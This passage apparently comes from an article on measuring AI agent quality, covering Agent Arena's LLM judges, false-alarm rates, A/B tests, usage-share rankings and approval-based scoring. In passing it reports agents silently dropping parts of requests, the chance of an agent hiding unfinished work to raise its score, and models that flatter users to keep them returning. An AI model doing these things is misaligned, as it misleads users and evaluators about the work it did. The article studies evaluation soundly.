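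Measured failure rates rose for most models after this change, but the ranking stayed broadly the same. Using judges from different developers also limits the harm if one judge scores its own developer's agents too leniently.

When failures are rare, most of the sessions flagged by a majority vote of judges can still be false alarms. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a failure and each judge gets 10% of sessions wrong. A single judge flags 11.6% of all sessions, and 84% of those flags are false alarms. With three judges who make their mistakes independently, a majority flags 4.7% of sessions, but 59% of those flags are still false alarms. Real judges may be more accurate, but they may also make the same mistakes as each other. If false alarms are about equally common for every model, the index can still rank the models correctly while overstating how often they fail.

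### Tests inside products

A company with its own AI product can run a similar experiment, known as an A/B test, on its customers. It might give half the users of a writing assistant a new model for a month, leave the other half with the old one, and compare how many in each group are still using the product at the end. With 500,000 people in each group and about 40% of them staying, the 95% margin of error on the difference is only 0.2 percentage points.

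These tests can keep a person on the same model for weeks, so they can detect effects that build up slowly. For example, users might grow tired of a model's tone, or stop checking its work and run into trouble later. Agent Arena picks a new model for each session, so it can't easily connect such effects to one model.

But a company can misread its own test. People may come back more often because a model is useful, because it flatters them, or because it never quite finishes the job. Early users liked a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, which shows the risk of relying on such reactions alone. Companies also have little reason to publish these tests, and a result from one product may not hold in another.

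Pax Historia, a history-simulation game that runs on language models, publishes a ranking based on votes rather than an A/B test. It excludes a comparison if either model returns a blank response, invalid code or no events for the game. A model that fails half the time can therefore rank highly, so Pax Historia tracks reliability separately and considers it when choosing models for the game. Developers of other games could learn something from the ranking, but it would be little help to an insurer.

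### Why usage share is a poor measure of quality

Ranking models by market share requires neither votes nor experiments. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account, ranks models by how many tokens they process. Heavy use is some evidence that customers value a model, since most of them are spending their own money and can switch at any time. If a model keeps its customers while charging more than its rivals, those customers probably think it is worth the price.

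But usage depends on price as well as quality. On Arena's Coding Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,487 at a median cost of $33.11 per task, while GPT-6.1 Terra on its medium setting scores 1,190 at $0.22. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 30 tasks on Fable or 4,500 on Terra. If equal numbers of customers spent that much on each, Terra would rank far higher by number of tasks, but the two would tie by revenue. A developer can also raise its model's usage ranking by offering the model free for a few weeks.

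Counting tokens adds another distortion, because a model that uses 40,000 tokens on a job gets four times as much credit as one that does it equally well with 10,000.

Many people never choose a model. Suppose a coding tool accounts for 30% of a service's traffic, and nine in ten of its users keep the default model. If the tool's maker changes the default, about 27% of the service's traffic moves to another model, though none of those users has compared the two. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google and people who run free models on their own computers.

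Agent Arena removes most of these distortions by choosing the model at random and hiding its name. Usage share still helps buyers learn which models other developers find affordable and dependable, but it can't show which model does the best work.

### Can users tell whether the job is done?

A user who clicks "approve" may not have checked the work. In June, Arena examined requests that had several parts and found that agents covered every part in 58% of cases, left a part incomplete in 34%, and dropped one without saying so in 8%. A user who didn't notice the missing part could easily approve the result and praise the agent.

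Votes have the same weakness, as the mistakes on maths prompts showed, but the problem may be worse here. An arena voter sees two answers, so if only one includes a table of costs, it is easier to notice that the other lacks one. An Agent Mode user sees one result, which may be a program of several thousand lines. Arena stopped relying on users' objections for its Alignment Index partly to catch failures that users don't notice or report, which is strong evidence that users miss some.

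Arena keeps the Alignment Index separate from its main index. An agent that hides unfinished work could therefore raise its Task Completion score without being penalized in the overall ranking, although its Alignment score would fall if the judges noticed.

Missing feedback can also mislead. Suppose agents A and B each handle 1,000 tasks and satisfy 600 users. Half the satisfied users of each agent click "approve". Half of A's 400 dissatisfied users click "disapprove", but only a quarter of B's do, because B fails so badly that the rest leave without clicking. A's recorded success rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%, and B's is 300 out of 400, or 75%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the difference in feedback arises after the session starts.

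Arena sometimes replaces the assigned model with another when an agent's response seems likely to fail and ruin the session. This lets the user continue, but unless Arena counts the failure against the original model, the switch could hide the kind of fault that a buyer would want to know about.

### Who decides what counts?

Voters in a battle decide how much accuracy, speed or politeness matters, but with behavioural signals Arena makes part of that decision by choosing the signals and weighting them equally. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points on the Coding Index. On Task Completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1,346, ahead of Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. Those gaps may be noise, but someone who cared only about completing tasks would have no clear reason to choose Fable, which costs about four times as much per task as Sonnet.

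Equal weights are simple and hard to skew in a customer's favour, but they aren't neutral. They count avoiding faulty commands exactly as much as finishing the task, for no obvious reason. An agent that makes several bash mistakes, fixes them all and delivers a good program may suit its user better than one that makes no bash mistakes but builds the wrong thing. Publishing separate scores is more useful than arguing over a single correct formula, because readers can apply their own weights.

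Arena deserves credit for explaining the changes to Steerability and bash, and it promised to publish past scores recalculated under the new definitions. But outsiders can't recompute those scores without the sessions, which are harder to release than votes because they may contain a company's code and, since 27 October, material from a user's Gmail or calendar. Without revealing any conversations, Arena could publish a list of each session's model, date and outcomes, along with the chance that the model was assigned to it. That would let others check the arithmetic, but not whether an LLM judge had correctly labelled a complaint or a failed command.

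### Approval instead of preference

Agent Arena still depends mostly on what people like. Task Completion, Praise vs. Complaint and Steerability all reflect users' reactions, and only Bash Reliability measures something that happens on the computer. The three signals based on reactions made up 60% of the overall score in June, when there were five signals, and 75% after Arena dropped Tool Hallucination. The Alignment Index is closer to rubric grading, because judges apply written principles whether or not the user was happy.

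The main change is that users judge whether one result is good enough, using an approval button, instead of choosing the better of two answers in a battle. Approval suits work with a clear purpose, because a user who wants a working website doesn't need to see two. But approval has a ceiling, as a fixed test does. Two agents that each satisfied 99% of users would look equally good even if everyone who saw both results preferred the same one. Tool Hallucination had already reached its ceiling when Arena dropped it. Users may keep overall approval below the ceiling by giving better agents harder jobs, as they gave chat models harder prompts.

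Arena has brought back battles for work that people can compare quickly. Arena says that on 21 October it began showing some Agent Mode users two images and asking which they preferred. Five days later it started counting those votes in its image rankings. On 24 November it opened a leaderboard, also based on head-to-head votes, for 3D games, worlds and simulations.
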